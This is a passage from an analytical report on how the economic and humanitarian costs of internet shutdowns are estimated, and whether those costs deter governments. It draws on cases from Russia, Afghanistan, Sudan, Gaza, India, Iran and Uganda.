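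Top10VPN's figures for 2023 suggest another problem, which may explain much of the 2022 peak. In April 2023 a Brazilian court ordered a block of Telegram that lasted 48 hours, and Top10VPN put the cost at $46.2 million. West's formula gives the same answer with Brazil's GDP for 2020, the year COST uses:

$1,444.7 billion × 2/365 × 0.23% × 2.54 = $46.2 million

Using the same formula for the 56.4 days of Russian blocks that Top10VPN counted in 2023 gives:

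$1,483.5 billion × 56.4/365 × 0.23% × 2.54 = $1.34 billion

Top10VPN's figure is $4.02 billion, three times what West's 0.23% rate gives. Russia was blocking three networks, so Top10VPN seems to have applied the full rate to each one. But West meant that rate to cover all free services together, and losing three networks can't cost three times as much as losing all free services.

If Top10VPN also applied its rate separately to each app blocked in 2022, applying it only once would reduce Russia's cost that year from $21.59 billion to about $7.2 billion, and the world total to about $10 billion. Top10VPN may not have done this consistently, because its figure for Iran, which blocked two apps, is closer to the cost of blocking one.

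### How one estimate comes to look like several

In September 2026 the telecoms group Vodafone published a report on shutdowns that put their global cost in 2025 at "nearly USD 20 billion". Its press release attributes the figure to "modelling of major shutdown events". The release also reports 47% more hours of full blackouts, 66% more hours of social media blocks and around 800 million people affected. These three figures match Top10VPN's, so the $20 billion is almost certainly Top10VPN's $19.7 billion, rounded up.

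Vodafone's figure can be traced back through several steps:

1. Top10VPN calculated its total with COST.
2. COST uses CIPESA's framework for sub-Saharan Africa and West's formulas elsewhere.
3. West's formulas rely on projections from 2012 and two American studies.

The figures of about $20 billion in Vodafone's release, on Top10VPN's site and in a news article all come from one estimate. Vodafone might have checked the calculation before repeating it, but the matching figures aren't evidence that it did.

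Details also change as figures are repeated. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) attributes the $19.7 billion to "28 internet blackouts". Top10VPN counted 212 shutdowns in 28 countries, so the average cost was about $93 million, not the $700 million the article implies. Vodafone's release adds that losses fall disproportionately on low- and middle-income countries. That may be true relative to income, but Russia, which the World Bank has classed as high-income since 2024, accounts for 60% of the dollar total.

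Advocacy Assembly's guide to the methods lists Top10VPN's tracker as a separate resource alongside COST and NetLoss. It explains that the tracker uses COST, but someone skimming the list could easily count three methods instead of two.

The quickest way to check whether two estimates share a source is to look for matching secondary numbers, such as the 47% and 66% here. The next step is to find out who did the original calculation and which inputs they used. Two estimates support each other only if they could have disagreed, so a count of missing card payments can support a COST figure, but a newspaper report of that figure can't.

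### Who produces the estimates

Most of the organisations that publish cost estimates want fewer shutdowns. Top10VPN reviews VPNs, which are in greater demand when governments block apps, and its report recommends them as a way round the blocks. Top10VPN also openly opposes shutdowns and says it wants to keep attention on the damage. Daniel's article in Fortune calls it an "independent research firm", which leaves readers unaware of its commercial interest.

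NetBlocks, the Internet Society and CIPESA also oppose shutdowns. Facebook, which paid for Deloitte's study, loses users and advertising when governments block it.

Vodafone's licences oblige it to obey lawful shutdown orders, according to its *2026 Annual Report*. It loses revenue when it complies, and it wants governments to put orders in writing and accept independent oversight. A high cost estimate helps it argue for these safeguards without accusing any particular government.

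West wrote for a think tank and had no obvious commercial stake, but argued in the study for international action against shutdowns. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke were mainly presenting a new statistical method, and a large effect makes a better demonstration. Governments that order shutdowns have an interest in low estimates, and rarely publish any.

A figure is not necessarily wrong because its funder or publisher has an interest in it. Deloitte chose its lowest estimates even though Facebook was paying. Interests probably have more effect on which errors people notice. The Internet Society investigated NetLoss after its results, including the one for Iran, looked too low. A result of $1 billion a day would also have looked wrong, but $80 million might not have, and a campaigning organisation would have had less reason to question it.

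### What pushes estimates up and down

| Direction | Bias | Estimates affected | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Counting postponed activity as lost | West, COST, CIPESA, Deloitte | Four times too high if people catch up on three quarters |
| Up | Assuming all digital activity stops | West, COST | Unknown |
| Up | Adding the American multiplier | West, COST outside sub-Saharan Africa | 2.54 times |
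| Up | Using a normal day's output during unrest | West, COST, CIPESA, Deloitte | Unknown |
| Up | Raising digital economy shares by a fixed 10% a year | COST for G-20 countries | 2.6 times after ten years |
| Up | Charging the full rate for each blocked app | Top10VPN | Apparently three times for Russia |
| Down | Leaving out offline businesses that rely on the internet | West, COST | Unknown |
| Down | Missing informal trade | Estimates based on official GDP | Possibly a third or more |
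| Down | Leaving out lasting damage to investment | West, Deloitte | Unknown |
| Down | Using GDP from 2020 | COST | Grows each year |
| Down | Type share and factor of 100 | NetLoss | About tenfold in the Indian example |
| Down | Dropping service blocks after 365 days | Top10VPN | Up to $22 billion for Russia in 2023 |
| Down | Leaving out small local shutdowns | Top10VPN | Unknown |

The two groups don't cancel out. For a shutdown of a few hours, the estimates from West's formulas and COST are probably too high, because people make up much of the lost activity afterwards and there is little time for lasting damage. For a shutdown of several months, it is much harder to say whether the estimates are too high or too low. People find other ways of working, which lowers the daily loss, but firms also close and investors leave, and none of the methods measures these effects well.

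People who estimate shutdown costs often mention only the biases that make their figures too low, as West did in calling the $2.4 billion total conservative. But an estimate that leaves out real losses can still be too high if other biases inflate it.

### Choosing a figure for the purpose

The best way to estimate the order of magnitude is to use two methods that don't share inputs and publish the range. For the Indian example, the range would be a few hundred million to a few billion dollars. A figure such as $12,353 million suggests a precision that no method has. Giving the loss as a percentage of GDP for the period also helps readers judge whether it is plausible. A claim that a national shutdown destroys 56% of output, for example, needs much better evidence than a formula.

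COST can roughly rank national shutdowns if the countries are all inside or all outside sub-Saharan Africa. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2024* places Pakistan and Myanmar above Sudan, but that comparison is unreliable because the Sudanese figure comes from CIPESA's framework and the other two from West's. Even when the framework is the same, a ranking in dollars mostly reflects the size of each economy and the length of the shutdown. Small differences are meaningless, such as Venezuela's lead over Myanmar in Top10VPN's report for 2025, where the gap between $1.91 billion and $1.89 billion is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. NetLoss is unsuitable for rankings because its type share can make blocking one app look costlier than cutting off the whole internet.

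Top10VPN's dollar totals aren't suitable for showing a trend because the rules changed in 2023 and a single country can more than double the total. Its hours of full blackout are a better measure because neither the 365-day rule nor the added platforms affect them. Those hours rose from 21,952 in 2023 to 37,997 in 2024 and 55,700 in 2025. Top10VPN counts overlapping blackouts separately, so the increase shows that blackouts became more extensive, not that the average person was offline for longer. To measure a trend in cost, an analyst would have to recalculate every year's cost with the same rules and fixed digital economy shares.

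In court, a modelled national figure can help show that a shutdown was serious, for instance when judges ask whether it was proportionate. It isn't enough on its own, because the government's expert can reduce it tenfold by changing one assumption. Deloitte's study has a further problem, because Deloitte states that nobody except Facebook may rely on it "for any purpose whatsoever" and that it did not corroborate the information it used. Better evidence would combine operators' records of when and where service stopped with data on sales or payments in that area and in a similar area that stayed online.

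National estimates are no use for a compensation claim, because a claimant has to prove its own loss. The calculation starts with the profit it would have made, not its revenue. Suppose a shop normally sells $1,000 of goods a day and keeps 30% after paying for stock. During a five-day shutdown its sales fall to $400 a day, and in the following week customers buy $500 more than usual. The shop has lost $3,000 in sales and recovered $500, so its lost profit is 30% of $2,500, or $750. A claim for its normal revenue over the five days would have been $5,000.

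## Accounting for humanitarian and social harm

Compensation claims cover only lost profit, and national estimates count little besides output, so they give almost no weight to people who produce little. Deloitte's averages work out to $2.36 per person for a day offline in a high-connectivity country and six cents in a low-connectivity one. The Global Network Initiative's figure for Ethiopia is half a cent, which reflects Ethiopians' low earnings rather than their need for a connection.

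GDP can also stay the same while people become worse off. When Afghanistan lost its phone and internet services for 48 hours in 2025, a woman who sells cheese and yoghurt had to visit her shopkeepers by taxi instead of ringing them. She made no profit in those two days, according to *Out of reach* (2025), a paper by the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA). But her fares were income for the drivers, so GDP may hardly have changed. Fear, missed lessons and deaths have no market price.

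The usual starting point for this kind of harm is *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) that drew on consultations and 80 written submissions from governments, international bodies and campaigners. The office found that shutdowns harm work, schooling, health care and aid. In Somalia, for example, aid workers had trouble collecting data and monitoring deliveries. The report gives examples of this harm but no counts. Its only totals for damage are economic, such as West's $2.4 billion, and even for those it describes "a considerable gap in reliable data".

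### How a shutdown harms people

**Emergency and hospital care.** Some of the clearest evidence comes from the Afghan shutdown, which also stopped calls and text messages. Afterwards, UNAMA's human rights staff interviewed 111 people in 32 of the 34 provinces. A nurse in Laghman described a pregnant woman who arrived with severe bleeding while the hospital's ambulance was out of service. Staff could not phone for another, so someone carried a message to the provincial centre. This took hours, and the baby died.

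In Zabul, a health worker said that three children died because the hospital could not ask their families to fetch blood. A doctor in Badghis said that five malnourished children died on the first night because an understaffed hospital could not call in doctors. An aid organisation reported that at least two elderly people died after delays at a border crossing. All of these deaths are based on what interviewees told the mission. The interviewees were not a random sample, so their accounts cannot be used to estimate a national total.

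In February 2024 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, seized internet providers in Khartoum. Two thirds of the population lost their connection for more than a month, according to Access Now's *Internet shutdowns in armed conflict*. Cash was scarce, so many people bought food with Bankak, a banking app that needs the internet. A pharmacist in Shendi wrote that people there could no longer buy food or medicine. A government shutdown would cause harm in the same way.

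Volunteers in Khartoum also relied on online donations to provide food and medicine to over a million people, according to Sudan Tribune's *Internet outage halts food aid, leading to deaths in Khartoum* (2024). In Khartoum North, they suspended every community kitchen and reported several deaths from hunger, according to Dabanga's *Food kitchens halt in Khartoum North as people die of hunger*. Dabanga's *Emergency room* reports that three central kitchens stopped in Jebel Aulia, south of the capital. These reports come from the volunteer groups themselves. The million includes everyone who was at risk because they depended on the kitchens, not only those who went hungry.

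**Warnings of attack.** Access Now also gathered evidence in Gaza, where Israeli attacks and fuel shortages had disabled much of the network. The group's online form drew no replies there, so a local researcher interviewed 46 people in person (*Annex I*, 2025). Some people in Gaza and Sudan had walked into areas under sniper fire without knowing it. Others stayed at home because they didn't know where the fighting was, and came under bombardment hours or days later. According to one testimony, paramedics at Al-Shifa Hospital guessed the location of strikes from the sound.

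During the strikes on Iran in March 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *Iran internet shutdown violates rights escalates risks to civilians* (2026) that the shutdown kept people from information about safety measures, food and shelter. It gave no casualty figures.

**Contact with family.** A woman in Gaza's Nuseirat camp told Access Now that she had spent weeks trying to reach her relatives. When she got through in mid-January 2024, she learned that a bomb had killed two of her nephews. In Afghanistan, a man in Kabul missed his father's funeral because nobody could tell him about the death.

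Shutdowns also distress relatives abroad, whom an estimate of the country's GDP would not cover. An opinion piece from Canada, Healthy Debate's *The deafening silence* (2026), argues that Western clinics are poorly prepared for patients who have heard nothing from family in Iran for over a week.

**Education.** Internet restrictions in Kashmir lasted long enough to disrupt whole courses. OHCHR found that they limited students' access to online classes and teaching materials. *Telemedical education during national emergencies* reports that slow 2G connections also made it harder for health workers to keep up with clinical guidelines and research. Neither source measures the effect on learning. An exam board could compare results in Kashmir with those in similar districts, but restrictions on movement in Kashmir would also have affected results.

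In May 2026 Golnaz Esfandiari and Hannah Kaviani, in *Žene snose najveći teret blokade interneta u Iranu*, reported for Radio Free Europe that women were bearing the heaviest burden of Iran's shutdown. They describe an editor in Tehran, an online yoga teacher and a village mother who sold home-made food through Instagram, all of whom had lost their source of income. Three cases can't show how many women lost work, but sales like the mother's are often informal, so a GDP estimate could miss the loss of someone's entire income.

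### Who bears the harm

In many countries only well-off people can afford fixed broadband, so cutting mobile service may leave most of the population with no internet, according to OHCHR. West's formula treats a mobile cut as a partial loss for the country, but a poor household can lose all its access. Vodafone's 2026 report likewise finds that the harm falls disproportionately on low-income households and rural communities, which have the fewest alternatives.

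Shutdowns can do more harm to people who depend on the state. In India, Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation warn that welfare programmes increasingly require an internet connection, so a shutdown can interrupt access to food and social security. Disabled people may also lose tools that have no offline equivalent. Advocacy Assembly cites Mohammed Kimbugwe, a disability rights advocate who could not use his transcription app during a shutdown.

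The 48-hour shutdown did extra harm to Afghan women because of restrictions already in place. The Taliban require them to travel with a male guardian in many situations, and some could not reach theirs. One woman could not take her seriously ill sister-in-law to hospital in time because no men were at home. A businesswoman who was in Kabul when the phones went dead had to persuade her mother to let her keep working. She also had to promise not to travel outside her home province again, which may restrict her business for years.

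A shutdown can also harm people who never go online, so the number of internet users doesn't show how many people it harms. OHCHR reports that only 19.1% of people in the least developed countries had internet access, but someone without it who eats at a community kitchen still needs the cook to have a connection.

### Did the shutdown cause the harm?

Governments often cut the internet during violence, so many people die during shutdowns for unrelated reasons. A shutdown causes a death only if the person would have lived had the connection stayed on. The death of the baby in Laghman is a fairly strong case, because a phone call could have brought an ambulance. The broken ambulance was also a cause, but that doesn't rule out the shutdown as one.

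The deaths in Badghis are harder to judge because the hospital was short of staff and its patients were severely ill, so some of the five children might have died anyway. Comparing these deaths with the hospital's records for ordinary nights would help show how many the shutdown added. UNAMA's paper describes no fighting there, so the shutdown's effect would be much easier to isolate than in Gaza or Sudan.

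Shutdowns can also hide harm that they did not cause. In January 2026, Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026) accused the authorities of blocking the internet to conceal the extent of their crackdown on protesters. OpenGlobalRights' *Weaponizing internet shutdowns in Iran* describes a mother in Tehran opening one body bag after another in search of her daughter. If security forces killed the daughter, an estimate of the shutdown's harm should exclude her death but include the family's wait for news and the loss of evidence.

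Hiding the violence may lead to more of it, because forces that expect no witnesses may act with less restraint. This is hard to test because the shutdown also prevents people from counting the dead. *Disconnecting Dissent* cites research by Anita Gohdes which found that shutdowns in Syria's civil war were associated with more deaths. But an army may cut the network because it is about to attack, in which case deaths would have risen anyway.

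Harm that occurs during a shutdown isn't necessarily caused by it. Access Now found that at least 70 of the 313 shutdowns in 2025 (22%) coincided with grave human rights abuses, across 21 countries, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns*. This doesn't show that the shutdowns contributed to the abuses. The same caution applies to the shutdown in Tigray, which took place amid what OpenGlobalRights' *Weaponizing internet shutdowns to evade accountability for rights violations* calls "a humanitarian disaster and war crimes". Attributing a share of the deaths there to the shutdown would require evidence about individual cases, such as patients whom an ambulance could have reached if the network had been working.

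The way researchers collect testimony can bias the results too. Access Now received its 75 Sudanese accounts through an online form, which excluded people who stayed offline or had died. People with bad experiences may also be more willing to take part. So although testimony is good evidence of how a shutdown harms people, it is poor evidence of how common those harms are.

### What a medical study would need

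Medical journals seem to contain little or no research that measures patients' health after a shutdown. *Managing health systems under armed conflict*, for example, lists communication outages among Iran's wartime problems, alongside attacks on hospitals and disrupted drug supplies, and the effect of the outages would be hard to separate from the rest. Access Now cites a study of Gaza's university students which found that trouble getting online was associated with high levels of anxiety and depression, but the students with the worst connections may also have lived closest to the fighting, which could explain their distress.

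A study of a different kind of disruption shows that humanitarian harm can be measured. *The effects of India's COVID-19 lockdown on critical non-COVID health care* followed 1,489 dialysis patients who were alive at the end of April 2020. It scored how badly the lockdown had disrupted each patient's care, then recorded who died from May to July. An increase of one standard deviation in the score, a typical difference between patients, was associated with a 2.1-percentage-point higher chance of dying, compared with an overall death rate of 10.8%. Given the margin of error, the increase could be anywhere from about zero to four points.

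Researchers could study a shutdown in the same way. They would start with a list of dialysis or maternity patients from before the cut, find out which of them missed treatment because of it, and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. An existing list would include patients who died before telling anyone what happened to them. The comparison would need to account for how ill each patient was at the start.

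Power failures are of limited use as a comparison for internet shutdowns. *When the lights went out* describes how, when Portugal lost electricity in April 2025, hospitals could not contact each other and the emergency number was temporarily unreachable. There was no war or unrest at the time, but the hospitals were also running on generators, so the effects of losing communications are hard to separate from those of losing power.

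### Shutdowns with no end

Harm is harder to account for when a shutdown has no clear end. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), written for Access Now, reports that indefinite shutdowns are increasing each year. It uses testimony from 2024 to 2026 from places including Myanmar, Sudan, Gaza and Annobón, an island in Equatorial Guinea. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* adds that Tigray, which was previously offline for two years, faces renewed restrictions. Access Now has also published a dashboard of shutdowns still in force.

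Access Now argues that an official announcement doesn't prove that people can use the internet again. The authorities may lift an order while towers are still in ruins, or restore service only in the main town. Traffic is also an imperfect test. If half the population has fled, traffic may never return to the Internet Society's 80% threshold, even with a perfect connection. For humanitarian purposes, it would be more useful to record separately when residents can again make a call, send money and load a web page.

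The harm per day also changes as a shutdown continues. Families may find a courier to carry money, which makes each further day less dangerous. Missed schooling does more harm per day as it accumulates, because a pupil can make up two days, as Afghan girls who study online may have done in 2025, but not two years. Multiplying the first week's harm by the length of the shutdown would therefore overstate some losses and understate others.

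### Four ways to include the harm in a decision

**People-days without access** are the number of people who lost a service multiplied by the number of days they went without it. This measure counts a farmer and a banker equally. The service has to be specified, because a day without foreign websites is much less dangerous than a day without phones. Dawn's *Iran's internet blackout enters 77th day* (2026) reports that Iran's second shutdown had passed 1,824 hours, or 76 days, by 15 May. For 90 million people, that makes 6.8 billion people-days, about 80 times the figure for Afghanistan's whole population over two days. But the two figures measure different losses, because Iranians could still use many domestic services while Afghans could not even phone a doctor.

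**Service-by-service counts** measure what a shutdown prevented, such as ambulance calls, cash transfers and lessons. One Afghan health worker said that dozens of emergency calls normally came in from the districts each day and that they stopped during the shutdown. If the usual number was 40, the hospital missed about 80 calls in two days. Call logs can provide such a figure without relying on anyone's memory.

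**Willingness to pay** is the most that people would pay to keep their connection for a day. It can include the value of things GDP leaves out, such as news from relatives. Researchers can instead ask how much people would want to be paid to go offline. The answers are usually higher because people's incomes don't limit them.

**The value of a statistical life** is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together prevent one expected death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $20 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $200,000.

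The table applies these measures to the Afghan shutdown. It assumes that Afghanistan has 43 million people and an annual GDP of $17 billion, and that half the population normally uses a phone. The figure of 20 cents a day is only a guess.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People-days without a phone | 43m × 50% × 2 | 43 million |
| Lost output, by West's method without the multiplier | $17bn × 2/365 × 4.9% | $4.6m |
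| Willingness to pay | 43m × $0.20 | $8.6m |
| Deaths reported to UNAMA | 1 + 3 + 5 + 2 | At least 11 |
| Deaths valued at 100 times average income | 11 × $40,000 | $0.44m |
| Deaths valued at a typical American rate | 11 × $10m | $110m |

These amounts should not be added together. A trader's willingness to pay for a phone already includes the profit it brings in, so adding lost output would count that profit twice. The death count is incomplete, and the shutdown may not have caused all 11 deaths.

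The result depends mostly on the value assigned to each death. At the American rate, the 11 deaths cost more than the $93 million that Afghanistan produced in those two days. The lower rate is scaled to income, as is common in such calculations, so it has the same problem as GDP, and an Afghan child's death is valued at 1/250 of an American's.

### Objections to pricing the harm

One objection is that the method is wrong for these deaths. People who accept a small payment for a tiny risk have not agreed to a price for their own child's life, and Afghans had no say in the risk. Willingness to pay has a similar weakness, because a family with no money can offer nothing for an ambulance, however badly it needs one.

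A deeper objection is that rights should not be traded away for any benefit. OHCHR states that blanket shutdowns "can never be justified", which would make a cost estimate irrelevant to whether a government may order one. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights chief, also argued that the costs "virtually always exceed any hoped for benefit", according to Scoop's *Internet Shutdowns*. Her argument, unlike OHCHR's, depends on weighing costs against benefits, and the 2022 report doesn't measure either well enough to prove it.

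OHCHR accepts that a government may block a single service in the most exceptional circumstances if the block is proportionate, and Vodafone wants governments to show that a restriction's benefits outweigh its social, economic and security harms. Officials can't apply either test without some account of the humanitarian and social harm. If the only number they have is lost GDP, they may treat the other harms as zero.

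The best compromise seems to be to report deaths and people-days alongside the money, without converting them, because a single total is easy to misuse. On the lower figures, the Afghan shutdown's lost output and deaths come to about $5 million. An official who wanted to repeat the shutdown could call that cheap, but would find it harder to say the same of a list that includes eight children and a newborn baby.

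## Judging whether cost has restrained governments

Campaigners hoped that estimating the cost of shutdowns would make governments more reluctant to order them. If it has, governments should be ordering fewer shutdowns than they otherwise would, choosing shorter or narrower ones, or reversing them sooner. That comparison is hard to make because nobody can count the shutdowns that a government considered and decided against.

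### The record since 2023

Access Now's current counts, published by Rosson and Anthonio, are 289 shutdowns in 2023, 304 in 2024 and 313 in 2025, up from an average of about 200 a year from 2019 to 2022. The latest increase is only 3%, but it would be 6% if measured against Access Now's original 2024 count of 296, reported in TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* (2025). Summaries of these counts also need checking, since UN Geneva (2026) gives at least 300 incidents over the last two years, which is roughly the figure for one year, while the two-year total is 617.

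The true number of shutdowns is probably much higher. Access Now lists 17 that Russian authorities imposed inside Russia in 2025, but its partners report hundreds to thousands of local cuts there since May of that year. Access Now is still verifying those reports.

Service blocks account for all of the recent rise.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shutdowns (Access Now) | 289 | 304 | 313 |
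| Service blocks (Access Now) | 58 | 77 | 94 |
| All other shutdowns | 231 | 227 | 219 |
| Hours of full blackout (Top10VPN) | 21,952 | 37,997 | 55,700 |

The third row is approximate because one entry can combine a service block with a wider cut. Hours of full blackout, in the last row, rose by about 150% in two years, so the table as a whole doesn't support the idea that governments are choosing narrower shutdowns, even though the first three rows would on their own. Governments and armed groups also cut off satellite internet, one of the few ways around a blackout, 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024.

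In the Internet Society's data for 2019 to 2025, 70.8% of shutdowns lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days. Cost may be one reason they are so short, but many of the events that prompt them are short too. A government that cuts the internet to stop cheating on an exam has no reason to keep it off once the exam is over.

### India's decline

India is the most promising example of restraint. It had 65 shutdowns in 2025, its lowest number since 2017. Its share of the world total fell from 63% in 2020 to 21% in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026). Part of that fall came from increases elsewhere, especially in Myanmar, which had 95 shutdowns in 2025.

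The reasons for India's shutdowns make it look less likely that cost has restrained governments there. Protests triggered 8% of shutdowns in 2021 and 47% in 2025, while the share triggered by communal violence rose from 6% to 24%. India had a little over 100 shutdowns in 2021. Protest shutdowns rose from about eight that year to about 31 in 2025, and communal violence shutdowns rose from about six to about 16. All other shutdowns fell from about 90 to about 19.

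If officials had become more worried about economic losses, protest shutdowns should have fallen too, unless protests became much more common. A more likely explanation is a change in Jammu and Kashmir. The region accounts for just over half of India's shutdowns since 2016, and many of its earlier ones accompanied security operations. Officials there have also used other restrictions. In December 2025 they banned unauthorised VPNs for two months, and police reportedly penalised about 800 users. In October 2026 authorities cut the internet in parts of Delhi, the capital, during protests over the electoral roll.

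### Why a rising total can't show that cost has no effect

The number of shutdowns depends on how often governments want one and how often something stops them. Suppose governments would have ordered 400 shutdowns in one year if cost didn't matter, but cost prevented 100, so the tracker recorded 300. The next year there were more wars and protests, so governments would have ordered 450, but cost prevented 137 and the tracker recorded 313. The total rose even though cost prevented more shutdowns.

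The numbers above are invented, but demand for shutdowns has probably grown. In 2025, conflict was the leading trigger for the third year in a row, with 125 shutdowns in 14 countries. More people are online, so cutting them off does more to disrupt an opposition. Trackers have also become better at finding local cuts, which raises the count even if governments don't change what they do.

A better test would hold the demand for shutdowns constant, for example by comparing how one government handled similar protests before and after its economy moved online. Another test would look for decisions that make sense only if officials cared about the economic loss, such as cancelling a shutdown they had already announced.

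### The ruler's calculation

A ruler who cares only about staying in power should shut down the internet if

gain in the chance of staying in power × value of staying in power > ruler's share of the loss × national loss

The ruler's share of the national loss can be small. It includes lost tax revenue, losses at companies that the ruler's allies own, and any support the ruler loses among people the shutdown makes worse off.

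Suppose that staying in office is worth $10 billion to a president, counting money, patronage and safety from prosecution. Shutting down the internet for one day raises the president's chance of surviving a wave of protests by one percentage point, which is worth $100 million. Each further day adds half as much as the day before. The country loses $100 million a day, and the president bears 5% of that, or $5 million.

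The president orders the shutdown and ends it after five days, because the fifth day is worth $6.25 million and a sixth would be worth only about $3.1 million.

Now suppose the economy comes to depend more on the internet, and the national loss doubles to $200 million a day. The president's share is $10 million, still only a tenth of what the first day is worth, so the decision to shut down doesn't change, but the shutdown ends after four days instead of five. A tracker would still record one shutdown, and the total national loss would rise from $500 million to $800 million, so no one could tell from either number that cost had shortened the shutdown.

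Cost would prevent this shutdown altogether only if the national loss exceeded $2 billion a day. The president's share of the loss matters just as much. If the president bore 60% of it, the original cost would allow a one-day shutdown, but double that cost would prevent even one day.

A shutdown can hurt traders while the government that orders it stays in power, as happened in Uganda. The government blocked social media before the January 2021 election. Elizabeth Nagunda, a rice trader in Kampala who advertised and took orders online, saw her sales nearly stop, according to The Star's *Tech giants’ dreams of free Internet wither in African backlash* (2021). President Yoweri Museveni won a sixth term. In January 2026 the government cut access again, and Museveni won a seventh.

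Sometimes the people who order a shutdown bear none of the loss. In 2025 Access Now recorded 18 shutdowns that governments, armies or hackers imposed from another country. For example, Russia hit Ukraine's power grid, and Thailand cut connections to border areas of Myanmar. An attacker may want the target's economy to suffer, so a higher cost estimate could make the shutdown more attractive. The same can be true inside a country when an army cuts off an area its enemy holds.

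The calculation also leaves out motives other than survival. *Internet Shutdowns, Sovereignty, and the Postcolonial State in Africa* (2024) argues that shutdowns are more than a blunt tool of censorship and links them to the inequality between poorer countries and large American or Chinese technology companies. A government that can't get a platform to remove posts it considers dangerous may block the whole platform. That government might accept a loss that seems too large for the political gain alone.

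### Which governments order shutdowns

If cost strongly restrained governments, shutdowns should be rarer where the economy depends more on the internet, even among countries with similar politics. Most research has focused on the politics.

The clearest pattern is that national shutdowns are more common on days with elections, protests or coups. From 2018 to mid-2021, there was one on about 1.6% of election days, 0.9% of protest days and two of seven days with a coup, compared with about 0.1% of other days. Accidental outages did not become similarly common on those days, so damaged or overloaded networks are an unlikely explanation. Creamer Media (2026) describes a book on 11 African countries that finds the same link with elections and protests. According to a chapter heading in *Despots and Disruptions*, a study of Africa, rulers who have been in power longer are more likely to order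 shutdowns. But those rulers are mostly authoritarian, so the length of their rule may have no separate effect.

In *Blocking the Bottleneck*, Freyburg and Garbe (2018) examined internet provider ownership and shutdowns in 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa from 2014 to 2016, ten of which had shutdowns. For each election, they recorded whether the country was an autocracy, whether the state owned a majority of at least one provider, and whether people outside the government had committed election violence. They then looked for combinations of these conditions that always occurred with a shutdown or never did.

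| Combination | Elections | Shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy with a state-owned provider | 6 | 6 |
| No state-owned provider, with election violence | 4 | 4 |
| Democracy with a state-owned provider | 14 | 0 |
| No state-owned provider, no election violence | 9 | 0 |

The perfect fit is less impressive than it sounds, because there are three yes-or-no conditions and 33 cases. Some of the coding was also debatable. Freyburg and Garbe classed Gabon as a democracy, although the best-known ratings did not, and they had to judge whether blocks in Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea were related to the elections. They didn't include the cost of a shutdown or the size of the digital economy, so they couldn't directly test whether cost restrains governments.

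It does report that, in autocracies, state ownership of internet providers was associated with more shutdowns. On a simple cost argument, ownership should make a state more reluctant to order a shutdown, because the state loses the provider's revenue. The ease of giving orders to a state-owned company seems to outweigh that loss.

Private providers can refuse, but few did. When Uganda ordered a social media block in 2016, the major providers, including MTN and Airtel, complied. Vodafone Uganda, which belonged mainly to British and Dutch companies, kept its connection working. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that owners based in established democracies may face more pressure at home over human rights, though this case is weak evidence because it covers only one company in one election.

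Research on whether economic dependence on the internet restrains governments is mixed. Jan Rydzak, a political scientist, found that shutdowns in non-democracies became more common as more people went online, up to a threshold, and then became rarer. We would expect this pattern if rulers weigh benefits against costs, and the benefit of silencing people grows first while the cost catches up later. Kathuria's study of India also reported fewer shutdowns in cities with more digital activity.

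But places with large digital economies also tend to be richer and to have stronger courts, and their governments can afford surveillance and filtering that make shutdowns unnecessary. Any of these differences could explain why they have fewer shutdowns. A convincing study would need to find a change in economic dependence that had nothing to do with politics, such as one caused by the arrival of a new cable, and compare how officials responded to unrest before and after it.

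Governments also seem to copy their neighbours. The Internet Society found that a country with no previous shutdown in its data had a 9.5% chance of a first one in a given year if a bordering country had had a shutdown the year before, and about a 1% chance if not. If seeing a neighbour lose money deterred governments, the first figure should be lower than the second. However, neighbours often share conflicts and crises, and the Internet Society says the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

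Governments that shut down the internet once usually do it again. Rosson and Anthonio found that only 23 of the governments recorded as ordering shutdowns from 2016 to 2024 did so in just one calendar year. The cost of one shutdown has therefore rarely been enough to prevent the next.

### Does a shutdown help the ruler?

The evidence that shutdowns help rulers stay in power is weak. If they don't help, there is no gain to weigh against the cost.

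Navid Hassanpour, a political scientist, argued that Egypt's 2011 shutdown made the uprising worse for Mubarak. On 28 January, the first day of the cut, protests spread from Tahrir Square to many parts of Cairo. Hassanpour suggested that the cut angered people who had paid little attention to politics, sent people outside to find out what was happening, and left protesters to organise locally, which made them harder to police than a single crowd. But activists had already called mass protests for 28 January, a Friday, and people were leaving mosques all over the city, so protests might have spread that day even with the internet on.

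Rydzak's later work on India compared protests with and without shutdowns. Violence tended to grow from day to day during a blackout, while the effect on peaceful protests was unclear. Rydzak argued that peaceful protest needs more coordination than a riot, so people who can't communicate turn to violence. The same pattern could also appear if officials cut the internet when they already expect violence to grow. Rydzak and two colleagues then found that protests in African countries often continued through shutdowns.

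A newer study used a better comparison, though it examined a milder restriction. Uganda introduced a daily tax on social media use in July 2018. Levi Boxell and Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld used a weighted mix of other countries to estimate what would have happened without the tax. The tax reduced the number of Twitter users by about 13%, but observed protests rose by 47%. This result may not apply to a total shutdown, because a tax is much weaker and this one gave people something new to protest about.

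Nepal's government had a similar experience in September 2025, when it banned 26 social media platforms that had failed to register. The ban set off mass protests, which expanded to corruption and the economy. More than 75 people were reportedly killed. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

None of this proves that shutdowns generally fail. Rulers order shutdowns when they are already in trouble, so some would have fallen anyway, and studies of protests miss those that a shutdown prevented. Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026, and Museveni is still in office. A shutdown may also help security forces hide killings or plan an attack, even if it brings more people onto the streets.

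Officials decide based on the gain they expect from a shutdown. If they believe it will save the government, evidence that it may provoke more violence could change their minds more easily than a larger estimate of lost GDP. In the example above, the president stops wanting a shutdown once the expected gain falls to zero, whatever the national loss.

### Afghanistan's reversal

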